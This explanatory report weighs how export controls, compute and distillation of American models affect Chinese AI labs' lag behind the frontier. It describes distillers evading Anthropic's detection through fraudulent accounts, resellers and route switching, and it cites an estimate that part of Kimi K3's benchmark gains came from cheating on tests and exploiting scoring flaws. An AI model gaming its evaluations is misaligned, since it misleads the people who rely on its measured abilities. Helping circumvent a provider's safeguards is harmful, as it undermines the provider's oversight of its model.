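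Later training stages can produce large gains. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140.5 on the company's own version of Epoch AI's index. That gain of about ten points equals about eight months of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 1.3 points a month. Researchers had to find out by experiment how to achieve it without a better pretrained model.

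The controls therefore affect experiments more than final training runs. A Chinese company has enough computing power for a run as large as most of Anthropic's, but not for the years of experiments that made such a run worthwhile, so it must either do without the results or wait for them to leak. Anthropic evidently thinks such information would help its rivals. It let the evaluation group METR study how much AI was speeding up its research, but in the resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

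Researchers disagree about how much compute it takes to find a good method. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) tested several methods on small language models of two sizes. It classed the Transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, as dependent on large amounts of compute. Other methods, such as FlashAttention, which speeds up a central step of the calculation, helped even when compute was extremely scarce. The paper concludes that AI could keep improving under hardware controls.

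*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimated how much compute went into developing the pretraining methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3. FlashAttention took about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a six-thousandth of what Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used to train R1. A laboratory with few chips could clearly have developed it. But the paper covers only methods that ended up in successful models, and developers also use compute on ideas that fail.

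Compute also limits what a company can do with a finished model. A company short of chips can serve fewer customers, so it earns less money for more chips. It can also run fewer copies of its model as research assistants. Epoch AI thinks AI assistance may have noticeably sped up research so far, and expects this effect to grow enough within a few years that it could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed fixed.

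### Whether better ideas can make up for a tenfold shortage

In April 2026 Epoch AI argued that a company with a tenth of the leader's compute probably can't close the gap by inventing better methods or copying the leader's.

Epoch AI accepts that a shortage of computing power can help invention. A small laboratory loses less when a risky training run fails, so it can try designs that a leader with far larger runs would avoid. DeepSeek has produced several well-regarded methods, including multi-head latent attention, which cuts the memory a model needs to run, and GRPO, a reinforcement-learning procedure that many others have adopted.

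The leaders have advantages of their own. They can test more ideas, and some inventions, such as the Transformer, save proportionally more compute at larger scale. They also pay more, with junior research scientists earning around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI estimates that the leaders pay about twice as much even after adjusting for purchasing power. OpenAI and Google developed modern large language models, the scaling laws that predict how they improve with size, and reasoning models.

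Epoch AI acknowledges that those inventions may not have required much compute, but replies that companies with a lot of compute still made them. This reply is weak because OpenAI and Google also had more money and more leading researchers, so we can't tell from their record which of these advantages mattered.

The argument about copying is better supported. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend several times as much on experiments and other development as on their final training runs, so copying evidently hasn't spared them most of the cost of research. Epoch AI also cites an economic study which found that when companies working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%, a firm's own market value rises by 2–3%. That effect is too small to suggest that spillovers could make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power, though Epoch AI acknowledges that market value isn't the same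 as model quality.

A company that has the chips can copy a method very quickly. Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method within about two weeks of o1's announcement.

Epoch AI concludes that training on a stronger model's outputs could shrink a tenfold gap by a factor of several, but probably not close it. If that factor is three, the remaining 3.3-fold gap implies a lag of about five to eight months, again close to the measured one. Epoch AI calls its evidence limited and doesn't rule out another breakthrough as large as reasoning models letting a company with little compute compete at the frontier. Even so, it thinks the gap between the United States and China is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years.

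### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. According to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), the company reported training a model on the level of GPT-4 for $5.6 million. That is $2 for each of the 2.8 million H800 chip-hours DeepSeek reported. The figure covers the final run and omits staff, failed experiments and earlier models. If the final run took the same share of research compute at DeepSeek as at MiniMax and Z.ai, that compute would have cost about $24 million to $47 million in total.

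GPT-4 was 21 months old by then. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, matching it would have taken about one twenty-third of the original compute. A cheap model at GPT-4's level was therefore close to what the trend predicted, though the company that built it was Chinese and little known.

R1, which added reasoning to V3, followed in January 2025 and came close to o1, then four months old. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* reports that the Nasdaq index fell by over 3% on 27 January, and calls the models a stark illustration of why the controls may be speeding up Chinese AI progress. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes the wider argument that if such models need so little compute, the controls rest on the false assumption that competing at the frontier takes huge numbers of the best chips.

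R1 does appear to have taken surprisingly little compute. If the compute required falls sixfold a year, four months of progress should cut it by a factor of 1.8, yet Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much as o1. The difference at equal capability may be smaller. Epoch AI guessed o1's figure by assuming that OpenAI built it on GPT-4o and used little compute in the later stages. R1 was also probably somewhat weaker, with 139.3 points on Epoch AI's index against 142.5 for o1 on Anthropic's version of it.

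The rest probably reflects the sudden arrival of a new method. According to the figures in Kaplan's article, GPT-4o and o1 were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but o1 scored 15 points higher on Anthropic's version of the index. Reinforcement learning had produced this very large gain in a stage of training that developers had barely used. Any company with a good pretrained model could now try the same method, and DeepSeek had just finished training such a model.

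The DeepSeek case showed that a capable follower with a modest number of chips could copy a major advance within months. It did not show what the controls would do once they took full effect, because DeepSeek had used chips that were legal when Nvidia sold them. RAND argued that the company's success exposed gaps in the rules, including slow updates that let Chinese buyers stockpile chips, smuggling, and poor oversight of manufacturers such as TSMC. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* credited DeepSeek with genuine breakthroughs but attributed part of its success to failures in the early controls.

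The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* argued that the controls were meant much more to limit China's total training resources than to stop any single project. By that standard, one impressive model is weak evidence of whether they work. The argument is sound, but its supporters need to show that the smaller total has measurably slowed Chinese developers. Otherwise, no model China released could ever count against the policy.

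Later results fit this reading better than the one that prevailed in January 2025. DeepSeek did not release its next major version, V4, until April 2026. CAISI estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, whereas R1 had come four months after o1. But one company's schedule can slip for many reasons, and other Chinese laboratories released stronger models in between.

### Whether scarcity made Chinese laboratories more efficient

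Chinese researchers focused more on saving compute after 2022. Jin and colleagues found that China's research put more emphasis, relative to other topics, on compressing models, running them more efficiently, adapting them with few changes to their weights, and fitting them onto small devices. The timing fits the controls, but the data don't rule out other causes. Chinese companies earn far less from AI than American ones, so they would have had reason to economise even without the controls.

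Z.ai's GLM-5.4, released in November 2026, is a recent example of such savings. According to The Business Times, Z.ai built it on an existing model with 750 billion parameters (weights) and says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. If that is right, Z.ai can get the performance of a much larger model from chips that couldn't easily train or serve one.

The usual reply is that Chinese laboratories would have gained more with more chips. A method that doubles efficiency doubles the useful work of every chip, so it is worth more to a company with more chips. If the controls halved Chinese compute, scarcity would have helped China on balance only if it led to efficiency gains of more than a factor of two, Chinese researchers could not have found those gains with plentiful chips, and American laboratories did not adopt them.

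A factor of two is not implausible, since it equals less than five months of ordinary progress at sixfold a year. The third condition is the hardest to meet, because DeepSeek publishes its methods and American engineers read them. American companies, which spend billions of dollars on compute, also have a strong incentive to save it. Efficiency gains prompted by scarcity probably offset some of the effect of the controls, but there is no good evidence that they offset all of it.

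By keeping Nvidia's best products out of China, the controls gave Huawei customers it would otherwise have struggled to win. But they also limit how many chips Huawei can make, and so far China has lost far more compute because of the controls than it has gained from the domestic production they prompted. That could change in the 2030s if Chinese factories learn to make chips without foreign tools, and American rules would then have much less effect.

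### What Chinese developers report

Executives at Chinese laboratories have complained about the shortage. CSIS reports that DeepSeek's chief executive called the export controls his greatest challenge. Epoch AI quotes Tang Jie of Z.ai as saying that "the truth may be that the gap is actually widening". Executives can use such remarks to excuse delays or persuade Beijing to offer more support. But Z.ai is listed in Hong Kong and gains little by telling investors that its American rivals are pulling away.

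The most specific testimony comes from The Business Times, which reported a forecast that Moonshot's six-month release interval would at least double without overseas computing. The newspaper also reported that the new restrictions on overseas computing could push Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, from the end of 2026 into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Z.ai had originally planned to release it in November, and one source attributed the delay partly to American companies' safeguards against distillation.

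A longer interval between releases increases a company's average lag, because the lag keeps growing until the next release. The average lag exceeds the release-day lag by half the interval, so lengthening the interval from six months to 12 would add three months to Moonshot's average lag, even if each new model were as close to the frontier on release day as before. Unless other Chinese companies had lost their overseas chips too, the lag of the best Chinese model would grow by less, because those companies would release models in the meantime.

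The forecast depends on unnamed sources and on a complete loss of access, which the November rule may not cause if BIS grants licences. But Moonshot made it before the effects could appear, which is rare in this debate. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, so the company's next major model would arrive around January 2027 at the usual interval.

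## How much distillation shortens the lag

Training on the answers of stronger models probably shortens the lag of the best Chinese models by a few months. Nobody has measured the effect, and rough estimates run from about half a month to seven months. Distillation gives a follower worked examples of good reasoning very cheaply, but it transfers broad knowledge poorly, and the follower still has to do most of the reinforcement learning itself.

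### How a developer trains on another model's answers

The developer first collects prompts, typically about a million, such as mathematics questions, programming tasks or requests that require a search tool. According to Nathan Lambert's *How distillation is used today*, good prompts are often the hardest part to get. The stronger model (the teacher) answers them, and the developer throws out answers that fail a check, such as code that doesn't run. The weaker model (the student) then trains on the remaining text as it would in pretraining, by predicting each next token. If the teacher tends to test a formula on a small case before using it, the student becomes more likely to do the same.

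After that, the student writes many answers of its own, and the developer trains it again on the best of these and finishes with a lot of reinforcement learning. Lambert, who works on open models, thinks the teacher's data helps most in a new field, such as a physics benchmark on which American models are far ahead. Reinforcement learning rewards successes, so it starts slowly if the student almost never succeeds.

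A student model learns more from a teacher's step-by-step reasoning than from its final answers. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a small Llama model with 3 billion parameters on reasoning written by GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash Preview. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the student's score rose from 0.8% to 52–55%, compared with 3.4% for a student trained only on questions and answers. The reasoning helped much less on MATH, a set of competition problems, where students trained on it scored 12–16%, compared with 11% for questions and answers alone. Summaries of the reasoning also helped, though less than the full text, so a company that shows its customers only summaries still reveals useful training data.

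On-policy distillation is a more powerful version in which the student writes the answer and the teacher supplies its probabilities for every token. This corrects the mistakes the student actually makes. Customers of closed models rarely see those probabilities, so developers mostly use the method with open-weight teachers or their own models. Research notes titled *Kimi K3* describe how Moonshot trained nine specialist models with reinforcement learning, then used on-policy distillation to merge their skills into K3.

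Distillation involves little data. DeepSeek used about 800,000 of R1's answers to distill it into smaller models. Epoch AI estimates that these answers contain about 4 billion tokens, while *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) estimates 600 million. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, if there were 10,000 tokens in each of the roughly 10 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to it.

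Distillation also takes little computing. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* estimates that distilling R1 into a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters took 8.5 × 10²⁰ operations, nearly all of them to generate R1's answers. That is about 1/4,700 of Epoch AI's estimate for training R1 itself, or 1/700 if the answers ran to 4 billion tokens. Neither fraction includes the computing used to pretrain the Qwen model.

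Distillation can also be quick. According to *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Anthropic reported a 17-day distillation campaign by Z.ai against Claude Opus 4.8 in June and July 2026, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. Z.ai skipped pretraining for that release, so it had only the later stages of training to run.

### What the student learns and what it misses

*On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) tests skill and knowledge separately. Tang and Yang invented 25 "facts", each a random table that turns two digits into a third, so a model could only memorise them. They taught a student 20 of the tables and how to apply them one after another. Some teachers also knew the other five tables. Others knew how to solve branching problems, which require working out two results separately and then combining them.

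Across four small models, students whose teachers had the new skill solved 79% of branching problems of an unfamiliar shape, against 0.7% for students whose teacher lacked it. Students whose teachers had the new facts correctly answered only 13% of single questions about those facts and 0.5% of chained questions that used them. On real tests, the same method raised competition mathematics scores by 6.5 percentage points but did not improve recall of recent facts.

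The cause was mostly the training objective. If p is the teacher's probability for a token and q the student's, the two usual measures of how far apart they are, summed over all possible tokens, are:

forward = Σ p ln(p/q)

reverse = Σ q ln(q/p)

The reverse measure weights each token by the probability the student already gives it, so it does little to teach an answer the student would almost never give. When Tang and Yang switched to the forward measure, the students learned many more of the facts. Training on a teacher's finished text, as a customer would have to, resembles training with the forward measure. Ordinary distillation can therefore pass on facts, but only those that appear in the collected answers.

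Broad knowledge thus depends largely on how much text a model is trained on. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2026) used an open model pretrained on 4 trillion tokens. MiniMax's estimated 100 billion tokens would be 2.5% of that, and DeepSeek's 4 billion would be 0.1%. Nobody can ask enough questions to cover what a model learns from a large part of the internet.

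He and colleagues also found that a partly trained student gains less knowledge from a teacher than from ordinary text. Teachers were confident about mathematics and instructions but much less confident about general text. By the end of pretraining, the student had already learned 67% of the facts the teacher was most confident about and 5% of those it was least confident about. The remaining facts were therefore those on which the teacher gave the weakest guidance. Distillation at that stage improved reasoning but slowed the learning of facts. Using the teacher only where it was confident raised reasoning scores to 1.6–1.7 times those of ordinary training and kept about 97% of the factual recall.

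Long tasks are also difficult because a student model that has copied only good solutions has seldom seen how to recover from a bad step. If it makes an unrecoverable mistake on 1% of steps, it finishes a ten-step task about 90% of the time and a 200-step task about 13% of the time. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that such imitation is known to degrade badly over long tasks, even though the student's benchmark scores can come close to the teacher's. To learn to recover, a model has to make its own mistakes, which it does in reinforcement learning.

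Distillation transfers style most easily. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) trained models with under a billion parameters to summarise articles. Students of a reasoning model scored 75 on summary quality, against 57 for students of an ordinary model of the same size. They were no more faithful to the articles, and on short articles they were less faithful, scoring 55 against 74.

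### Results with larger models

DeepSeek's own distilled models are the best-known example. Epoch AI compares their scores with R1's on AIME and MATH, two sets of competition mathematics problems, and on GPQA, a set of science questions.

| Model | Active parameters (billions) | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
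| Distilled Qwen | 14 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Even the smallest model did well on MATH, but on GPQA, which has four answer choices per question, it scored only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry association, describes distillation as moving capabilities to smaller models with minimal loss, which is true of MATH but clearly false of GPQA. Epoch AI finds that distillation reduced the pretraining compute needed to reach the same score by a factor of several on GPQA and by a factor of some hundreds or more on MATH.

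A follower wants a model that is good at everything, so broader comparisons are more relevant. Olmo 3, a fully open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers also made other improvements, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on what distillation saved. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models do worse on tasks that require recalling a lot of knowledge, as one would expect from the controlled experiments.

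Unlike an outside distiller, OpenAI could use its teacher models' full probabilities and as much of their output as it wanted. From this evidence, Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation could shrink a tenfold compute gap severalfold.

### From compute saved to months

If distillation lets a follower reach a given capability with 1/s of the compute, it has the same effect as shrinking the leader's compute advantage by a factor of s. By the formula that relates a compute shortage to a lag, the months saved are

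12 × ln s / ln G

where G is the yearly growth of the leader's effective compute. A threefold saving at sixfold growth gives 12 × 1.10 / 1.79, or about seven months. The figures in this table are illustrations, because nobody knows s for any Chinese model.

| Compute saving (s) | Months saved, better methods only (G = 6) | Months saved, better methods and more chips (G = 24) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
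| 1.5 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 7.4 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 10.8 | 6.1 |

The right-hand column is more realistic for recent years, when the leaders have been adding chips quickly. At G = 24, a Chinese model that is six months behind with a threefold saving would have been about ten months behind without it.

Even this probably overstates the effect. The leaders also train on synthetic data, often from their own older models, so they get part of the saving too. The saving is also much larger for skills that tests measure well than for other skills. A follower can't learn from a model before its release, so distillation can't bring the lag below the time it takes to collect answers, train on them and release the result. Z.ai seems to have done this in a month or two, but a developer that also pretrains a new model needs longer.

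Kimi K3 allows a rough check that doesn't depend on guessing s. According to the newsletter review *On Kimi K3*, Ryan Greenblatt estimated that K3's pretraining was about eight months behind the frontier, but the model's lag on Epoch AI's index was 4.4 to 5.3 months. Moonshot therefore seems to have made up about three months after pretraining, through its own reinforcement learning, tuning towards benchmarks, and distillation. By this reasoning, distillation shortened K3's lag by less than three months, unless Moonshot also used a lot of distilled text in pretraining.

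### The dispute over Kimi K3

In July 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of using outputs from Anthropic's Fable 5 to build K3 (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). He also said that Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling American models on a large scale. China rejected the accusation, saying its AI industry had progressed independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026).

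Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, gave the most specific reply, reported in Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. He argued that distilling Fable 5 for K3 was implausible because Fable 5 came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, which would have left Moonshot 15 days to research, distil, train and release a frontier model. Anthropic had first launched Fable 5 on 9 June, but that still gives Moonshot about five weeks at most. Lambert also thinks the dates make it unlikely that distilling Fable 5 contributed to K3. *On Kimi K3* disagrees, suggesting that the Claude data came largely from Fable.

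Given the dates, Moonshot could have used older Claude models, and there is decent evidence that it did. *On Kimi K3* quotes a user who found that K3 called itself Claude about one time in ten. Lambert says models pick up such habits when they train on another model's text, and would be unlikely to without its reasoning. *Frontier models need only one text* tested whether three strong models could guess which model had written a passage. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised early Kimi and Qwen models fairly well, but it and the other two mistook the newest ones for Claude or GPT. That suggests the newer models' style had changed, but style is the easiest thing to copy, so the result is weak evidence of how much ability came with it.

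In *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026), researchers objected that US officials had offered no evidence of IP theft, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations. Moonshot says design changes made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as its predecessor, K2. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* describes how the company let the model practise in 51 million small virtual computers, a form of trial and error that a teacher model's answers can't replace.

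Gavin Leech, an independent AI researcher, guessed how much each source contributed to K3's "outsized benchmark gains". People often repeat his numbers as if they covered K3's whole capability.

| Source of the outsized gains | Share |
|---|---|
| Tuning the model towards benchmarks | 25% |
| Tuning towards common uses, and shallow generalisation | 20% |
| Cheating on tests and exploiting flaws in how they are scored | 20% |
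| Distillation from Claude | 15% |
| Real gains on unfamiliar tasks | 10% |
| New methods that American models did not already have | 10% |

Of the 15%, he attributed 3 points to simple distillation (copying Claude's outputs), 5 to having frontier models grade Moonshot's own synthetic data, and 7 to having them pick the best of K3's attempts. The outsized part of K3's performance might be the difference of about three and a half months between its lag on Epoch AI's index and its shorter lag on the Artificial Analysis index. If so, 15% of it is about half a month.

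A larger share for distillation is also defensible. If the three categories of tuning and cheating raised K3's scores without making it much more capable, distillation accounts for 15 of the remaining 35 points, or 43%. Leech published no method, so neither the half-month estimate nor the 43% deserves much weight.

K3 ranked near the top on general tests but scored less than half as much as the best American models on ExploitBench, a test of hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot trained mostly on Claude's answers about coding and general tasks. Anthropic's safety filters block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would contain little about hacking. The American models were tested with their filters off, so their scores included abilities that an outside distiller could hardly have reached.

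The pattern fits this explanation, but other evidence goes against it. *On Kimi K3* notes that the model did unexpectedly well on GeneBench-Pro, a test of judgement in computational biology, even though Fable refused most of its requests. If missing answers explained K3's weakness in hacking, it should have been weak on GeneBench-Pro too, unless another model taught it. Filters also don't seem to stop hacking skills from leaking, since Anthropic says Z.ai distilled them from several frontier models while building GLM-5.3. A simpler explanation is that turning a flaw into a working attack takes long, careful reasoning, and K3 trails in that more generally. Moonshot may also have included little hacking in its own training.

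### What official documents and public records show

In a joint advisory on 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies and called distillation the "critical core" of their strategy for developing models, as quoted in SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). R1's distilled versions showed that billions of tokens are enough to improve a model's reasoning, but the total does not measure how much weaker the Chinese models would have been without distillation.

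In November 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), AsiaOne's publication of the investigation, describes distillation moving from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and built 10,750 training examples for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. A former Alibaba engineer said the practice is attractive because a developer pays for an expensive answer once and can reuse it many times.

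The review is good evidence that distillation is common and that people in China discuss it openly. It is much weaker evidence about frontier models, because many of the documents concern small, specialised systems and companies are unlikely to publish how they collect data for their best models. Beijing's documents encourage distillation in general, largely to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, and do not tell companies to distil American models. Reuters's sources disagreed about how much distillation has narrowed the gap. A US official said Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

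The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, published *Minding the Gap* in October 2026. It mainly compiles allegations by American companies, including at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude, and traces how Chinese firms could pass the resulting capabilities on to the state. According to its online companion, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, the companies' figures are allegations that cover different periods and have not been independently checked.

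The report also charts the best American and Chinese scores on Epoch AI's index. The gap between them shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, then grew to 9 by November 2025. SCSP warns that "Convergence does not establish causation", and its dates support the warning. The gap closed fastest before the campaigns that Anthropic has reported, and was growing for much of the year before they became public. Companies could have been distilling unnoticed in 2024, but R1's release soon after o1 explains the narrowest point at least as well.

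The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group close to President Trump, argues in *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* that the best Chinese models have trailed by a steady few months since early 2025, and that a repeated cycle of distilling and releasing explains this better than independent work would. Without distillation, it says, the lead might be far longer than seven months. But a constant gap in compute would by itself produce an equally steady lag, so the pattern doesn't show which explanation is right.

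The newsletter essay *America First* raises the possibility that Chinese progress depends on American releases, but presents this as speculation. It suggests measuring the share of each foreign model's ability that comes from the public capabilities of American models, a statistic nobody yet collects.

### The case that distillation is a minor input

Sceptics accept that Chinese companies distil, but dispute how much they would lose by stopping. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the American AI company Zyphra, argues that a teacher model's answers mainly prepare a model for later stages of training, and that the big gains come from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, in which a model learns from its own attempts. DeepSeek showed early on that the preparation is optional by training a version of R1 from a pretrained model with reinforcement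 learning alone, though the process was less efficient and the result somewhat odd.

The essay also compares distillation with the way Western companies pay experts in mathematics, medicine or finance to solve problems and write down their reasoning, in effect distilling from people. China has plenty of such experts. Its companies prefer to distil from models because it is cheaper and less trouble, but they could hire people if they lost access to the models.

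Lambert reaches a similar view on technical grounds. He thinks a teacher's data accounts for a shrinking share of a model's performance as companies do more reinforcement learning. The strongest model often isn't the best teacher, and some open projects got better results from a smaller, unexpected one. A company that lost access to Claude could use open-weight models as teachers instead. American companies already do this. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in training its model Inkling.

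*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) gives the sceptics modest support. It predicted how good a developer's next model would be at each skill from the scores of the developer's previous model and strongest rival model. After controlling for the previous model's score, it found no evidence that a stronger rival led to a stronger successor. If copying from rivals drove most progress, the rival's score should have mattered. But the study was not designed to test for distillation and could not identify the mechanism.

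The sceptical case is stronger against the claim that Chinese progress would stop without American models than against the claim that it would be delayed by a few months, because hiring experts, finding good prompts and running less efficient reinforcement learning all take time. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* itself predicts a "temporary setback" if distillation were permanently blocked, worst for independent laboratories such as Moonshot and mildest for large technology companies with their own data. The Business Times' source described such a setback at Z.ai, another independent laboratory, and blamed American safeguards for part of the delay to its GLM-5.5.

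## What anti-distillation rules have changed so far

Nobody has shown that anti-distillation rules have made the best Chinese models lag further behind. The rules have made Claude and GPT harder to copy from and may have helped delay one Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.5, by a month or two at most. Otherwise, Chinese companies have opened new accounts or collected answers from other American models.

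The phrase "anti-distillation rules" covers four different barriers:

| Barrier | How it should work | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Customers promise not to train rival models on the answers | In force, and companies enforce them mainly by closing accounts |
| Refusing service by country or owner | Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries | In force, but a grey market resells access |
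| Technical measures | Software detects suspicious accounts, hides the model's reasoning or alters its answers | Anthropic has tightened detection and hidden more reasoning since February |
| Government action | Sanctions or trade restrictions punish companies that copy | Mostly accusations, advice and threats |

### Contracts and refusals of service

A contract binds only the customer who accepted it, and that customer is often not the company that uses the model's answers. According to Anthropic's September 2026 report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, resellers create thousands of accounts under false identities and pass on requests from Chinese developers. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors.

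To win in court, Anthropic would have to trace the text to a developer, prove that the developer trained on it, and find a court whose judgment the developer must obey. Anthropic's first report, from February, and its September report describe closed accounts, blocked requests and identity checks, but neither mentions a lawsuit. It is unclear whether a Chinese court would enforce the terms.

Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, argues that nobody could enforce a ban on distillation itself, because any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data. He wants the US government to instead punish the fraud that gives Chinese companies large-scale access. Fake accounts and stolen credit cards are also easier to prove than what happened in a rival's training run.

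Refusing service to China has not made access expensive there. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) cites Zilan Qian's profile of the grey market, which found Chinese users paying as much as 70–90% less than the official price for Claude. Smuggled chips, by contrast, cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. If the refusal had made Claude scarce in China, buyers there would probably pay a premium for it too.

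The discount exists partly because some resellers cheat, secretly substituting a cheaper model or splitting one subscription among several people. Resellers also earn money by selling records of their customers' conversations to Chinese developers. Uren expects government efforts against this market to have little effect because students, programmers and hobbyists help pay for it, and it supplies training data as a by-product.

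### Anthropic's counts

In February 2026 Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had made over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An exchange is one request and the model's reply. The September report lists new campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gives figures for five of them, totaling about 190 million exchanges.

| Company | February report (millions) | September report (millions) | Period of the September count | Average per day |
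|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 3.4 | 23 | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 0.15 | 12.1 | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | – | 3.4 | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | – | 0.4 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 | No figure | – | – |

DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but Anthropic counted DeepSeek for two weeks and Moonshot for three months, so DeepSeek's daily rate was more than three times as high. The February report gives no counting periods.

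A count of this kind is a product of three numbers:

detected exchanges = exchanges per day × days counted × share detected

The total rose about twelvefold between the two reports. Daily distillation would have grown that much if both reports covered the same number of days and Anthropic detected the same share of it each time. It would only have doubled if the second report covered three times as many days and Anthropic detected twice as large a share. The published figures are not enough to show which is closer to the truth.

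Anthropic's counts of Alibaba's exchanges with Claude are hard to interpret. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* describes a letter of 10 June to two US senators, in which Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, or 640,000 a day. At that rate, there would have been 59 million from May to July, but Anthropic later counted 151 million for those months. Alibaba's campaign may have sped up, since it peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or Anthropic may have later traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

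Not every exchange became training data. Over ten days, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's replies as if Kimi had written them. It saved at least some of these exchanges for training. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected.

Anthropic also has a commercial and political interest in reporting large numbers, although by reporting these it partly admits that its defences failed. Far fewer exchanges could be enough for a distiller. Developers typically use about a million prompts, so Anthropic would have had to stop more than 99% of Alibaba's exchanges to leave it with fewer than a million. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

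### Technical measures and what they cost honest users

Distillers are hard to spot because each account can look ordinary. The 28.8 million exchanges described in the June letter came from about 25,000 accounts, or roughly 26 a day per account, which a busy programmer could easily send.

Detectors can also flag many honest customers by mistake when nearly all customers are honest. Suppose a company has 10 million honest accounts and 25,000 fraudulent ones used for distillation, and its detector catches 90% of the fraudulent accounts but wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It would flag 22,500 fraudulent accounts and 100,000 honest ones. Closing every flagged account would therefore shut out more than four honest customers for each fraudulent account it stopped.

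Anthropic reduces this problem by looking for links between accounts and attributing the accounts to one organisation before it acts. It asks the owners of some suspicious accounts to verify their identity and closes the accounts of those who fail. It also strengthened its classifiers, programs that recognise attempts to collect training data, around the June launch of Fable 5.

Closing accounts has often moved distillation traffic without stopping it. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly shifted to a second group. US security agencies found that Chinese companies automatically changed access routes after a block, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

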